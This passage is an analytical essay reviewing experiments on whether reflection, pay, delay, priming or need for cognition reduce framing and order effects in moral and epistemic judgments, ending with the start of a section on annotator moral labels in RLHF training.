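Kneer and colleagues ran the second experiment because, in the first, pay and being told to expect to give reasons had seemed to bring people's answers slightly closer to philosophers' answers. With more people, both moved answers the other way, towards saying that Wanda knows the time. Kneer and colleagues count both as shifts, but only pay differed significantly from the control condition (p = 0.004, against 0.15 for reasons). They made 18 such comparisons across the five experiments, and 0.004 narrowly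 misses the threshold after a standard correction for that many tests. Chance is a plausible explanation for these shifts, and they suggest it for the contrast between the two experiments.

People who answered slowly of their own accord gave much the same answers as people who answered quickly. So did people who scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy analytic thinking.

### What these nulls rule out

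Participants were not asked for a moral verdict in any of the cases. The experiments also test whether reflection changes answers, not whether it shrinks the gap between framings. Two of them did include a gap that reflection might have reduced. In the control condition of the exam experiment, more than 80% said that Kate knew the date, but only about 30% said that she believed it. In the film studio experiment, people attributed knowledge and belief much more readily when the films got worse.

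For both, Kneer and colleagues report only whether the manipulations changed answers overall. That test would miss a gap that narrowed because the higher answers fell as much as the lower ones rose. The researchers plot the averages for every condition but don't report a test of the interaction.

They say the experiments would very probably have detected moderate effects, but "moderate" is larger than it sounds. In the first experiment, it means one condition differing from the other four by about 37 percentage points. The Gödel experiment had a 70% chance of detecting a "small to moderate" effect, which means a difference of about 24 points. The film studio experiment was more sensitive because it had more people and used a rating scale. It would usually have detected a difference of a third of a standard deviation between the control condition and any one manipulation.

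Kneer and colleagues reply that small effects wouldn't be enough to support the reflection defence, because the disagreements between laypeople and philosophers are so large. That is a fair answer to philosophers who hoped reflection would remove the disagreement, but it is less helpful if the goal is only to reduce a framing effect by a quarter.

They also suggest why reflection works on puzzles but not on their cases. People who think again about the bat and ball see that their first answer was wrong by their own standards, whereas people who think again about Wanda see nothing wrong and use the time to find reasons for what they already thought. They doubt that everyone in the control condition was already reflecting, because many people answered too quickly. The disease problem seems closer to Wanda than to the bat and ball, at least for a reader who sees only one version. If so, a technique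 could improve answers to puzzles without changing the difference between frames.

### Puzzles as primes, and pay

A critic could object that these manipulations didn't make people reflect. Kneer and colleagues reply that, counting earlier studies, researchers have now tried eight ways of inducing or measuring reflection without finding the expected effect. That number is less convincing because Isler and Yilmaz compared techniques and found that several popular ones had no effect even on puzzles. Telling people in advance that they will have to give reasons, and paying them, are more likely to have made them reflect.

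The case that a manipulation makes people reflect is weakest for the maths puzzle. The puzzle is a prime, an earlier task meant to make people think analytically during a later one. Kneer and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody had used this puzzle before, but they call the procedure standard. Paxton and colleagues, for example, used the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) as a prime before moral dilemmas.

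Primes of this kind have a poor record. Isler and colleagues list several that failed in large replications: a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker*, scrambled sentences containing words such as "reason", and fonts that are hard to read. They add that using the CRT itself as a prime gives unreliable results. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, argues more broadly that priming research in social psychology has had major replication failures, while framing effects have replicated. A maths puzzle may still make people more reflective in some cases. But when it doesn't change their answers, the most likely reason is that it didn't make them reflect, so the null result is almost no evidence about what reflection does.

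Like a prime, the debiasing training relies on an earlier task affecting a later one. The training shows people their mistakes, explains them, and tells them what to do next, whereas a prime leaves them to pick up the habit without noticing.

Knobe draws on the contrast between framing and priming to suggest that, if small cues don't shift people's judgments, framing effects may not reflect unstable judgment. He reports that he simultaneously finds the sure programme right under one wording, finds the risky one right under the other, and thinks the wording can't matter. On this view, more thought might make people aware of the conflict without changing either intuition.

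Payment works on puzzles because they have correct answers, but promising double pay for the "right" moral verdict implies that the researcher has one in mind, and people may try to guess it. The sums were also small. Kneer and colleagues paid between 20 and 50 cents, so doubling it added at most 50 cents.

### Thin and thick reflection

Defenders of reflection could also say that they meant more than time, effort and attention. Kneer and colleagues call a conception of reflection thin if it requires only these, and thick if it requires more. The philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Kirk Ludwig both have thick conceptions. Kauppinen thinks that to find out what someone would say on reflection, a researcher has to talk with them, varying the examples, drawing out implications, and separating what a sentence means from what it merely suggests. In his view, a researcher who did this would be returning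 to "the good old Socratic method" and no longer running an experiment. Ludwig requires that the judgment rest solely on competence with the concepts involved.

Kneer and colleagues did not test thick reflection, but they give three replies to those who require it. First, they argue that philosophers themselves rarely reflect in this way. Readers of a famous case usually judge it straight away, and compare it with others only afterwards, to explain the pattern in their judgments. Second, if reflective judgments are by definition free of distorting influences, no experiment could ever find a bias in them, and a definition should not settle the matter in advance. Third, they accuse defenders of a bait and switch. The claim that only careful judgments should count is plausible when it means thin reflection, but a thicker requirement needs its own argument.

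These replies somewhat weaken a defence of existing philosophical practice, but they have little bearing on whether a Socratic conversation would make moral judgments less sensitive to wording. Such a conversation might do so even if philosophers never hold one before judging a case.

Kauppinen seems wrong, though, that nobody could test this experimentally. Researchers could train interviewers to follow a script, randomly assign people to an interview or a control condition, and then compare how much the wording affects each group's answers. Interpreting a smaller effect in the interviewed group would be harder, because an interviewer who varies the examples will eventually ask someone who read about 200 lives saved about the 400 deaths. Hearing the other wording may be enough by itself to reduce the effect, as in Druckman's experiment, so the researchers would need another group that only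 reads both versions.

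## Reflective people, and people who see both versions

Delays and prompts may not make people reflect much, so some researchers have instead compared people who habitually reflect more or less. If more reflection reduces framing effects, wording should affect reflective people less. In the larger studies where each person reads only one version of a problem, wording affects them about as much as it affects everyone else. Reflective people do answer more consistently when they read both versions, but they can do this even if wording influences their first answer as much as it influences other people's.

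### What the two measures capture

The original Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) had three puzzles, including the bat and ball. In another, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. How many days did it take to cover half the lake? The answer is 47, because the patch doubles on the last day, but many people halve 48 and say 24. In 35 early studies with 3,428 people, mostly college students, a third solved none of the puzzles and 17% solved all three.

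On the need for cognition scale, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I find satisfaction in deliberating hard and for long hours", and there are no right answers. Some items are scored in reverse, including one about being content that something gets the job done without caring how or why it works.

Both measures also capture things other than reflection. Researchers disagree about whether the CRT mainly measures skill with numbers, and someone can enjoy thinking without being good at it. But if wording affects high and low scorers equally, that is some evidence against the view that framing effects come from thinking too little.

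### People who read one version

The best-known positive result is in *Need for Cognition and Choice Framing Effects* (Smith and Levin, 1996). People made a choice about money in one experiment and a medical decision in the other, and each person saw one wording. In both, a framing effect appeared only among people low in need for cognition. LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that the samples were fairly small and that the high scorers' answers also leaned in the direction of the wording, though not significantly.

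In *Decision framing*, Simon, Fagley and Halleran (2004) first studied 206 people. The framing effect was absent only among those high in both need for cognition and maths skill, and asking for a reason made no difference. Their second study had 257 participants, some of whom had to write out the options as they would describe them to a friend. The effect was absent among people high in need for cognition who did this rewriting. Like the lists that Almashat and colleagues used, rewriting may make people produce the other wording themselves, though perhaps only people who like thinking do so.

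Both studies found a significant interaction, but the groups were small. If the 206 people were evenly divided by wording, need for cognition and maths skill, each group had about 26 people, and the gap between wordings among people high in both traits had to reach about 27 points to be significant. An ordinary gap of 20 points would usually not have been significant. The second study also tested a different combination from the first, so it was not a replication.

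Larger studies found a much weaker link. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's study of 365 students and seven problems, the correlation between need for cognition and following the wording was 0.02. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* reports two further experiments, one with 190 undergraduates and one with 316 online workers. Participants imagined that a $600 investment had gone bad. They could accept a sure outcome, described either as keeping exactly $200 or as losing exactly $400, or take a one-third chance of keeping everything. The gap between the two wordings was 24 points among the students and about 17 among the workers.

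The experimenters then checked whether each person had chosen the option that their wording favoured. Across all 506 people, the correlation with following the wording was 0.02 for the CRT and 0.08 for need for cognition. Neither was significant, and both were positive, which means that high scorers followed the wording slightly more often. The 95% confidence interval for the CRT is about −0.07 to 0.11. At the lower end, someone one standard deviation above average on the CRT would have a frame gap about 7 points smaller than an average scorer. At the lower end of the interval for need for cognition, the gap would be less than 1 point smaller.

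*Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* offers a simple explanation for the conflicting findings. If the true relationship is very weak, some studies will find it significant and others won't, depending on their size and on luck. Many studies also split people into high and low scorers at the median, as Smith and Levin did. This treats someone just above the median like someone at the top, which usually makes a real relationship harder to detect but can sometimes make a chance one look significant.

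### Larger framing effects among reflective students

The most recent large test, *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (Reyna, Roue and colleagues, 2025), found an effect in the opposite direction. In it, 648 students and 259 certified public accountants each read the disease problem and a business problem, one worded as gains and the other as losses, so nobody saw two versions of the same problem. The instructions stressed that all the numbers were exact.

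Accountants, who work with numbers for a living, had a frame gap of 36 points, compared with 35 for the students. Their gap was also no smaller than the students' on the business problem. The next table divides people by their CRT score.

| Puzzles solved | Frame gap, students | Frame gap, accountants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 points | 33 points |
| 1 | 38 points | 30 points |
| 2 | 36 points | 56 points |
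| 3 | 44 points | 25 points |

The gap was significant at every score in both groups. Among students, the gap was more than twice as large for those who solved all three puzzles as for those who solved none. The accountants' results showed no clear trend.

Reyna and colleagues explain this with fuzzy-trace theory, which Reyna helped to develop. It holds that people take in both the exact numbers and the bare meaning of a problem, but rely mostly on the meaning. Under the gain wording, the disease problem becomes a choice between saving some people and perhaps saving none, which favours the sure programme. Under the loss wording, it becomes a choice between some people dying and perhaps nobody dying, which favours the gamble. The exact numbers don't counter this impression, because both programmes save 200 people on average. On this view, competent adults normally rely on meaning, so there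 is no reason for reflective people to do so less.

The same people also made choices in which one option did have a higher average value. In one, they could take $1 million for sure or a gamble worth about $1.4 million on average, with a 1% chance of getting nothing. Across this choice and a related one, high CRT scorers were more likely to pick the option with the higher average value (p < 0.001). The CRT therefore predicted some of these people's decisions, but not their resistance to wording.

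The evidence is too weak to conclude that reflection makes framing effects larger. Among students, most of the increase in the framing effect is between those who solved no puzzles and those who solved one. Some of the students who solved none may have been barely paying attention, and careless answers depend less on the wording. For students and accountants together, the interaction between wording and CRT score was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Still, a study this large should have detected any strong protective effect.

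### Both versions, 50 minutes apart

A null result for need for cognition could mean that the questionnaire doesn't measure anything relevant, or that students at Princeton don't differ enough. LeBoeuf and Shafir's second study addresses this worry. They paid 292 Princeton undergraduates to complete a one-hour set of questionnaires containing both versions of the disease problem and both versions of the vote between Frank and Carl.

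Students read the two disease versions about 50 minutes apart. In between, they read the two voting versions, about 25 minutes apart. Unrelated tasks filled the rest of the hour. LeBoeuf and Shafir randomised which wording each student read first. They also changed the names, from programmes A and B to Omega and Gamma, and from Frank and Carl to Bill and Steve. Students completed the need for cognition questionnaire last, and LeBoeuf and Shafir again divided them at the median.

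| Gave the same answer to both versions | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 79% | 65% |
| Voting problem | 68% | 56% |
| Both problems | 52% | 33% |

All three differences were significant, but the one for the voting problem is less secure, because students who answered it consistently had almost the same average need for cognition as those who didn't (19.7 and 18.2 on a scale from −72 to 72). On the disease problem, the averages for the two groups were 21.7 and 12.6.

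LeBoeuf and Shafir then analysed only the answers to the version each student read first, as in an ordinary between-subjects experiment. On the disease problem, 25% chose the risky programme if they first read about lives saved and 57% if they first read about deaths. Neither this 32-point gap nor the 16-point gap on the voting problem differed significantly between students high and low in need for cognition.

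This null result is weak evidence by itself. With about 70 students in each cell, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' gaps on the disease problem is about 11 points, so even if the gaps had been identical, the confidence interval would have extended about 22 points either way. The claim that wording initially affects reflective people just as much therefore also depends on the other studies, especially LeBoeuf and Shafir's seven problems and the two experiments on the $600 investment.

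### How people can be consistent and still depend on the wording

LeBoeuf and Shafir explain the higher consistency by how students respond to the second version. Before repeating the earlier choice, a student has to notice that the problem matches an earlier one, remember the earlier answer, and see that choosing differently would be inconsistent. People who enjoy thinking are plausibly more likely to get through all three steps. But these steps come after the first answer, which the first wording has already influenced.

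An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that 200 people read both versions of the disease problem, half starting with each wording, and that everyone repeats their first answer.

| | Chose the risky programme first time | Chose it second time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people who read "saved" and then "die" | 30 | 30 |
| 100 people who read "die" and then "saved" | 60 | 60 |

Everyone is consistent, yet the frame gap in first answers is still 30 points, the same as if nobody had seen a second version. At least 30% of these people would have given a different pair of answers if they had started with the other wording.

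Combining the first and second answers would hide this. Under the "saved" wording, 30 people from one group and 60 from the other chose the risky programme, or 90 out of 200. Under the "die" wording, the total is also 90. A researcher who looked only at these totals would conclude that wording made no difference, when in fact the wording people saw first affected both their answers. Discarding inconsistent people wouldn't help, because everyone gave the same answer to both versions.

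Real people are less tidy, but LeBoeuf and Shafir's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the first wording still influenced second answers. On the disease problem, 28% of students changed their answer between versions. Three quarters of them changed in the direction the wording favoured, so 21% of students switched with the wording and 7% against it. Overall, the risky programme was therefore 14 points more popular under the "die" wording. That figure is the average of the gaps in first and second answers. The gap in first answers was 32 points, so the gap in second answers must have been about −4 points.

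The minus sign means that the students who had started with "die" and were now reading "saved" were still about 4 points more likely to choose the risky programme than those who had started with "saved". This difference would have stayed at 32 points if everyone had repeated their first answer, and would have reversed to −32 if the first version had had no lasting influence. The actual result is close to the midpoint between those two outcomes.

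Such a result could arise because some students repeated their first answer while others followed the new wording. It could also arise because students compared the versions and worked out a preference that depended on neither, as a defender of reflection would hope. If the first-answer gap and the direction of the switches were the same in both groups, the same calculation gives a remaining difference of about 11 points for students high in need for cognition and −3 for those low in it. This fits LeBoeuf and Shafir's view that the reflective students were more often repeating themselves. But each figure has a standard error of at least 8 points, so some of the reflective students may have been resolving the conflict between the versions instead.

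Other studies have not separated consistency from resistance to wording. Stanovich and West reported in 1998 that people who avoided framing effects had greater cognitive ability, but they gave each person both versions and counted matching answers. LeBoeuf and Shafir object that this does not show whether more able people resist the first wording they read. The same objection applies to Lawson and colleagues' finding that people who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more consistent even when they read the two wordings on different days.

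### Time and disguise

If people are consistent because they recognize the earlier problem, they should be less consistent when more time separates the two versions. In *A New Look at Framing Effects*, Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) had 102 people answer both versions of several problems in two sessions a week apart. Wording still reliably affected choices between sure and risky options. It also affected ratings of things when a single property was described positively or negatively, such as an operation's 80% chance of success or 20% chance of failure. LeBoeuf and Shafir report that in this study need for cognition was unrelated to how strongly wording affected a person's answers. They suggest that after a week even thoughtful people may not see the connection between the versions.

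This is plausible, but the comparison between 50 minutes and a week is weak evidence for it. LeBoeuf and Shafir's result for the disease problem corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16 between need for cognition and consistency. With 102 people, Levin and colleagues had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a correlation that small, so they could easily have missed an equally large advantage after a week. Lawson and colleagues' high CRT scorers were also more consistent after at least a day, which suggests that time alone may not remove the advantage, though those people may simply have answered more carefully.

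Disguising the problem seems to matter more. Reyna and colleagues' participants answered a gain problem and a loss problem one after the other, but one was about a disease and the other about business. Framing effects were no smaller on the second problem than on the first (p = 0.60). Only 42% of students and 49% of accountants chose the sure option both times or the risky option both times, compared with the 72% of LeBoeuf and Shafir's students who gave matching answers to the disease problem. Students who switched followed the wording four times as often as they went against it. The participants had no reason to connect the two problems, so they had no earlier answer to stay consistent with.

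People usually meet a real moral question once, in a single description, or again later with the details changed. Someone who is very consistent when two versions appear close together in a survey may be no more consistent than other people in those situations.

### Reflective people and order effects

Repeating an earlier answer makes reflective people consistent across two wordings, but in an order experiment the same habit can produce an order effect. Reflective people could carry their verdict on Push over to Switch, unless they are also better at noticing how the cases differ.

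The limited evidence suggests that more reflective people don't make more stable judgments. Kneer and colleagues report that Weinberg and colleagues (2012), in *Restrictionism and Reflection*, and Gerken and Beebe (2016) tested this using need for cognition and the CRT. High scorers' judgments of philosophical cases were no less sensitive to the order of the cases, the print font or contextual priming. The order result is the most useful because font and priming effects have a poor replication record.

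Weinberg and colleagues suggest that reflective people may be open to the same kinds of influence as others, but in slightly different ways. A zero correlation could then result from two opposite tendencies cancelling out, with some reflective people carrying a verdict over from one case to the next and others distinguishing the cases more sharply. To test this for Switch and Push, researchers would need to compare people who score high and low on reflection, looking at both the size of the order effect and how often they rate the two cases the same.

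The one apparent exception is a finding by Pinillos and colleagues (2011) that high CRT scorers were less likely to show the Knobe effect, in which people more readily call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. Kneer and colleagues reply that this supports the value of reflection only if the effect is a bias. It is debatable whether harm should affect judgments of intention, whereas the choice between "200 saved" and "400 die" should not affect a judgment, at least when the numbers are exact.

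## What reflection does change in moral verdicts and principles

Reflection can change which verdict people reach even if the wording or order of cases affects them as much as before. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment with academics, for example, reflection made ratings of Push and Drop harsher. Other researchers have looked for such shifts in dilemmas where killing one person saves several, with conflicting results about their direction.

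### Time and the utilitarian verdict

Dale and Gawronski (2022) follow the psychologist Joshua Greene in calling a judgment characteristically utilitarian if it maximizes overall welfare, and characteristically deontological if it agrees with moral rules, norms or duties. In Push, approving of the push is the utilitarian verdict and condemning it is the deontological one. According to Greene's dual-process model (summarized in Patil 2021), deontological decisions come from an automatic, emotional system and utilitarian ones from deliberate reasoning. If the model is right, people who think for longer should be more willing to push.

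Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, found some support for this. In two experiments, they either gave people a short or a long fixed time to answer, or encouraged them to answer quickly or to deliberate thoroughly. Faster answers were more often deontological in dilemmas like Push, where saving many people requires manhandling an innocent person as a means. But comparing fast with slow answers can't show that extra time changes what people would normally say. Suter and Hertwig describe the result as an effect of inhibiting cognitive control, which hurrying is supposed to do.

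Patil also found, across eight studies, that people who reason better or rely more on reasoning tend to favour utilitarian verdicts. They may also hold different values from other people, so the finding doesn't show that reasoning produced their verdicts.

### Puzzles before dilemmas

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, tried to make half of their participants more reflective by giving them the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) before they judged three dilemmas. The other half took the test afterwards. One dilemma was a version of Push. In another, a submarine captain can save his crew only by shooting a dying crewman who is using up oxygen. In the third, a mother hiding from soldiers must smother her crying baby or everyone in the cellar will die. Participants rated the utilitarian action from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable),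 and those who had taken the test first found it more acceptable.

Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, repeated this experiment with less familiar puzzles and collected the results of earlier attempts to replicate it by Attie and Knobe (2017) and Fereday (2019). The sample sizes below for the first three experiments come from the published test statistics.

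| Experiment | People analysed | Average rating, puzzles first | Average rating, dilemmas first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton and colleagues | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 |
| Attie and Knobe | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 |
| Fereday | 84 | 3.54 | 3.66 |
| Pereira | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 |

None of the three replications found a significant difference. Their average effect, weighted by size, is about d = 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.18), compared with 0.43 in the original study. Pereira mentions one success, a 2014 experiment by Paxton and colleagues with a different dilemma, but it was small. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the 2012 study, though these probably overlap with the ones in the table.

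The original result now looks like a chance finding. This is weak evidence about reflection itself, because primes of this kind often fail to make people reflect.

### Strong arguments and time to consider them

The second experiment by Paxton and colleagues came closer to testing what philosophers mean by reflection. People read about consensual sex between an adult brother and sister, which most people condemn even when someone argues with them. They then read either a strong or a weak argument defending the siblings. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among people who had extra time to deliberate. If this result were reliable, it would be good evidence that time helps people respond to the quality of reasons.

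The effect did not replicate either. Herec and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment: Two Preregistered Replications*, gave Czech students a strong or weak argument and either no time or two minutes to think. Among the first 347 students, neither the argument nor the time made a significant difference. Among the next 717, the strong argument had a very small advantage, which was no larger for those who had time to think. Two minutes is eight times as long as the compulsory wait in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, so too short a delay is a less likely explanation for this failure. Herec and colleagues allow that the effect might exist in other populations or settings.

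### Thinking about reasons

One difficulty with the standard dilemmas is that people can refuse to push for different reasons. They may care about the norm against killing, give little weight to the number saved, or simply prefer not to act. The CNI (consequences, norms, inaction) model, which Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) defend in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, is meant to separate these reasons.

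The model assumes that a person decides by the consequences with probability C. If they don't, they follow the relevant norm with probability N. If they do neither, they choose inaction with probability I. In a dilemma like Push, where the action has more benefits than costs but a norm forbids it, the share of people who accept the action is then:

share accepting = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Suppose C is 0.2, N is 0.3 and I is 0.5, so 48% accept the action. If N rises to 0.5, acceptance falls to 40%. The same drop would occur if C fell to about 0.08 or I rose to about 0.64. Researchers can't tell from Push alone which of the three changed, so they add versions in which the costs exceed the benefits, or in which a norm requires the action instead of forbidding it.

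In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023), Ng, Luke and Gawronski report three experiments using 48 dilemmas of this kind. They told some people to think about reasons for their choices and others to rely on their intuitions. The final samples were 165, 249 and 503 people, according to *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025). People who thought about reasons were more sensitive to moral norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to consequences only in the second. Their general preference for acting was stronger in the first experiment, weaker in the second and no different in the third.

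One group in the third experiment thought about their intuitions before answering, but did not become more sensitive to norms. Differences in response time did not account for the results in any of the experiments. Ng and colleagues conclude that researchers should distinguish how much people think from what they think about.

This is a problem for the view that reflection makes people more utilitarian, because in a dilemma like Push, greater sensitivity to norms makes people less willing to kill. But no group answered without instructions, so the experiments don't show how thinking about reasons compares with people's usual way of answering. Kara-Yakoubian also reports that the experiments didn't control which reasons people thought about. A rule against killing may be the easiest reason to think of. In *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*,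 Bartels (2008) found that people's verdicts depended partly on whether the dilemma drew attention to rules or to consequences, and an instruction to find reasons might also draw attention to rules. The finding of greater sensitivity to norms also depends on the CNI model, which Baron and Goodwin have criticized for its assumptions, its choice of dilemmas and the robustness of its results.

Reflection didn't move moral verdicts in a single direction across these experiments. Extra time seemed to move people towards the utilitarian verdict in Suter and Hertwig's experiments, giving reasons moved them towards norms in those by Ng and colleagues, and the puzzles probably had no effect. We therefore can't identify the "more reflective" verdict by asking which one people move towards when they think more. A shift in verdicts is also harder to evaluate than a change in the frame gap. A smaller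 gap is an improvement whichever verdict is right, at least when the two descriptions mean the same thing, but a shift towards approving of the push is an improvement only if pushing is acceptable.

### Whether reasons change decisions

In the experiments described so far, people thought about a case before giving a verdict. *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of reasons given afterwards. People chose between two options in a moral dilemma, then read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and made a final decision. Those who read only opposing reasons changed their minds slightly more often than those who read only supporting ones. Whichever reasons they read, most people kept their first decision, and they rated the reasons on their own side more favourably.

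Ahmadi found the same pattern in an Iranian experiment whose Persian title means roughly "The imperviousness of moral decisions to logical reasons". In a related study, Rehren (2020) compared people's moral judgments over time. Some judgments changed, but it was hard to explain the changes as people changing their minds in response to reasons.

These results fit the idea that people use reasons to defend a decision they have already made, but there is a more charitable explanation. People who have already considered the opposing reasons have no cause to change their minds when an experimenter repeats them, and they naturally rate the reasons for their own choice more highly if those reasons led them to it. It would be worrying if people defended a verdict just as readily when something irrelevant, such as the wording, had produced it, because reading reasons might then make them more confident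 in that verdict.

To test this, an experimenter has to influence people's first verdict with something that isn't a reason, then see whether their principles change to match. Varying the order of cases is a good way to do this.

### Whether verdicts change principles

The Doctrine of the Double Effect holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. It is the standard explanation of why one may divert the boxcar in Switch, where the death is a side effect, but may not push someone in front of it in Push, where the death is the means. Someone who rates the two cases the same has less need for the doctrine.

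In Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, philosophers and others judged pairs of cases and then answered questions about general principles. One question asked whether using a person's death as a means to save several others is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. Answering "worse" endorsed the doctrine of double effect. According to Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first gave that answer, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first (p = 0.02).

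The experiment also included cases of moral luck, in which two people behave identically but only one does any harm, such as two drunk drivers, one of whom kills someone. Philosophers saw every version of the cases before they were asked whether they endorsed the doctrine. When the order of both pairs encouraged them to treat the cases differently, 70% endorsed it, compared with 28% when the order encouraged them to treat the cases alike. Among those with a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics, the shares were 62% and 29%.

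Schwitzgebel thinks philosophers use their skill less to apply principles consistently than to choose principles that rationalize their verdicts. The order of the cases influenced the verdicts, and some philosophers then endorsed a principle that fitted them. More training might make this easier, since a philosopher is quicker to see which principle fits a pair of verdicts. Schwitzgebel suspects that many non-philosophers did not connect the abstract question with the cases.

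But the results varied by principle. Order affected philosophers' endorsement of the Doctrine of the Double Effect and of a principle about moral luck, but not of a third principle about actions and omissions. Among non-philosophers, order affected only the third. Schwitzgebel and Cushman later listed the influence of the moral luck cases on the Doctrine of the Double Effect among the effects they had not predicted, so the difference between 70% and 28% needed replication.

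Their 2015 experiment provided a partial test. At the end, participants again said whether they endorsed the doctrine.

| Endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect | Philosophers | Other academics |
|---|---|---|
| Saw Switch first | 59% | 51% |
| Saw Push or Drop first | 62% | 58% |
| Saw Push and Switch | 63% | 60% |
| Saw Drop and Switch | 57% | 50% |

The order effect on principles did not replicate. The original account predicts more support for the doctrine when Switch comes first, but philosophers' support was 3 points lower in that order, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 points lower to 6 points higher. This interval excludes the 16-point difference found earlier. If both experiments measured the same effect, results this far apart would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the second experiment left out the moral luck cases, added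 the disease and meltdown problems, and told half of the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, too few for a direct comparison.

The case people saw did affect whether they endorsed the doctrine. Among the other academics, 60% of those who saw Push endorsed it, compared with 50% of those who saw Drop (p = 0.005). Philosophers showed a smaller, non-significant difference in the same direction. The doctrine treats the two cases alike, because pushing someone and dropping them by lever both use the death as a means. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that the physical contact in Push led people to judge it more differently from Switch than they judged Drop, and that people then found the doctrine a convenient explanation for the difference.

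Their own figures raise a difficulty for this explanation. The share of people who rated both cases the same fell by about 23 points when they saw Push instead of Drop, and by about as much when they saw Switch first. Yet seeing Switch first did not increase support for the doctrine. If people chose principles to fit their verdicts, both changes should have affected that support similarly. Perhaps Push is a more vivid example of using someone's death, and so makes the doctrine more appealing regardless of how people rate Switch.

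A second question was whether harming one person face to face to help several is better or worse than doing so less personally. Among philosophers, 32% of those who saw Drop said harming face to face was better, compared with 22% of those who saw Push. One would expect this shift if verdicts influence principles. But in both groups, more philosophers called personal harm better than worse, even though participants rated Push more harshly than Drop, so many people's principles evidently did not match the pattern in the ratings.

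### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) found another mismatch, between the principles that people's verdicts follow and the reasons they give. Participants judged pairs of cases that differed in only one respect. They judged harm used as a means to be worse than harm caused as a side effect, but generally did not mention this distinction when asked to justify their verdicts. They were much better at citing the difference between acting and failing to act. Asking people to justify a verdict may therefore produce a reason that had little to do with it.

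People may still have real reasons for their judgments. In "moral dumbfounding", people go on condemning something, such as harmless incest between siblings, after admitting that they can't say why it is wrong. Some psychologists take this as evidence that intuition comes first and reasons follow. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, argue that reasons can explain these judgments. But if harm was the participants' reason, they should have consistently stated, endorsed and applied a principle about harm, and *Reasons or Rationalisations* reports that few did.

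In a comment on *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Jeremy Pierce questioned calling the shift in principles a rationalization. He asked how it differs from the legitimate practice of working out which principle underlies our judgments about cases. Schwitzgebel replied that a rationalized principle could still be true, and that the problem is that it depends on factors the philosophers themselves would reject. This seems right. Fitting principles to verdicts is a reasonable method, but if order influences the verdicts, it will also influence the principles.

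### How reflection could still improve judgment

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith has used findings like these to argue that reflection is much less reliable than philosophers assume. *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) divides the case against reflection into two arguments. One is that reflection works only if we can identify why we hold our beliefs, which psychology shows we often can't. Ambardekar replies that reflection doesn't require this knowledge. A juror can ask whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict without knowing what first made them suspect the defendant. Similarly, a person can ask whether using someone as a means really is worse without knowing what led them to think so.

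The other argument is that reflection rarely changes our minds for the better. Ambardekar accepts that reflection is valuable only if it does change them for the better, but replies that the evidence concerns people thinking alone. In a disagreement, someone else raises objections that a person defending their own verdict would overlook. This fits the earlier finding that discussion reduces framing effects more when group members have read different wordings. However, Ambardekar claims only that critics haven't shown reflecting with others to be unreliable, not that it is reliable overall.

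Byrd (2022), in *Bounded Reflectivism and Epistemic Identity*, takes the middle position that the value of reflection depends partly on people's goals. People who want the truth may use it to correct mistakes, while people who identify with a belief may use it to defend that belief. In an experiment by Bago, Rand and Pennycook that Byrd cites, people who reconsidered their first judgments became better at telling real news from fake, but still judged news that suited their politics to be more accurate.

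Longer instruction may also achieve more than a brief prompt. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) found that teaching people philosophy changed their views on issues such as abortion and eating meat. These changes aren't necessarily improvements, but they show that reasoning can have larger effects than the small ones found when people read a few reasons in an experiment.

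## Reflective or quick moral feedback as training labels for AI

Developers train language models partly on labels from annotators, people who judge which answers are harmful, fair or morally acceptable. Annotators often work quickly. If wording sways their judgments as much as it sways those of participants in experiments, it also affects what the models learn. Developers could pay for slower, more considered labels, but they would get fewer for the same money. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what kind of error reflection removes.

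### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Position*, annotators compare pairs of answers. Developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer the annotators prefer, then tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

A common way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that:

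share preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

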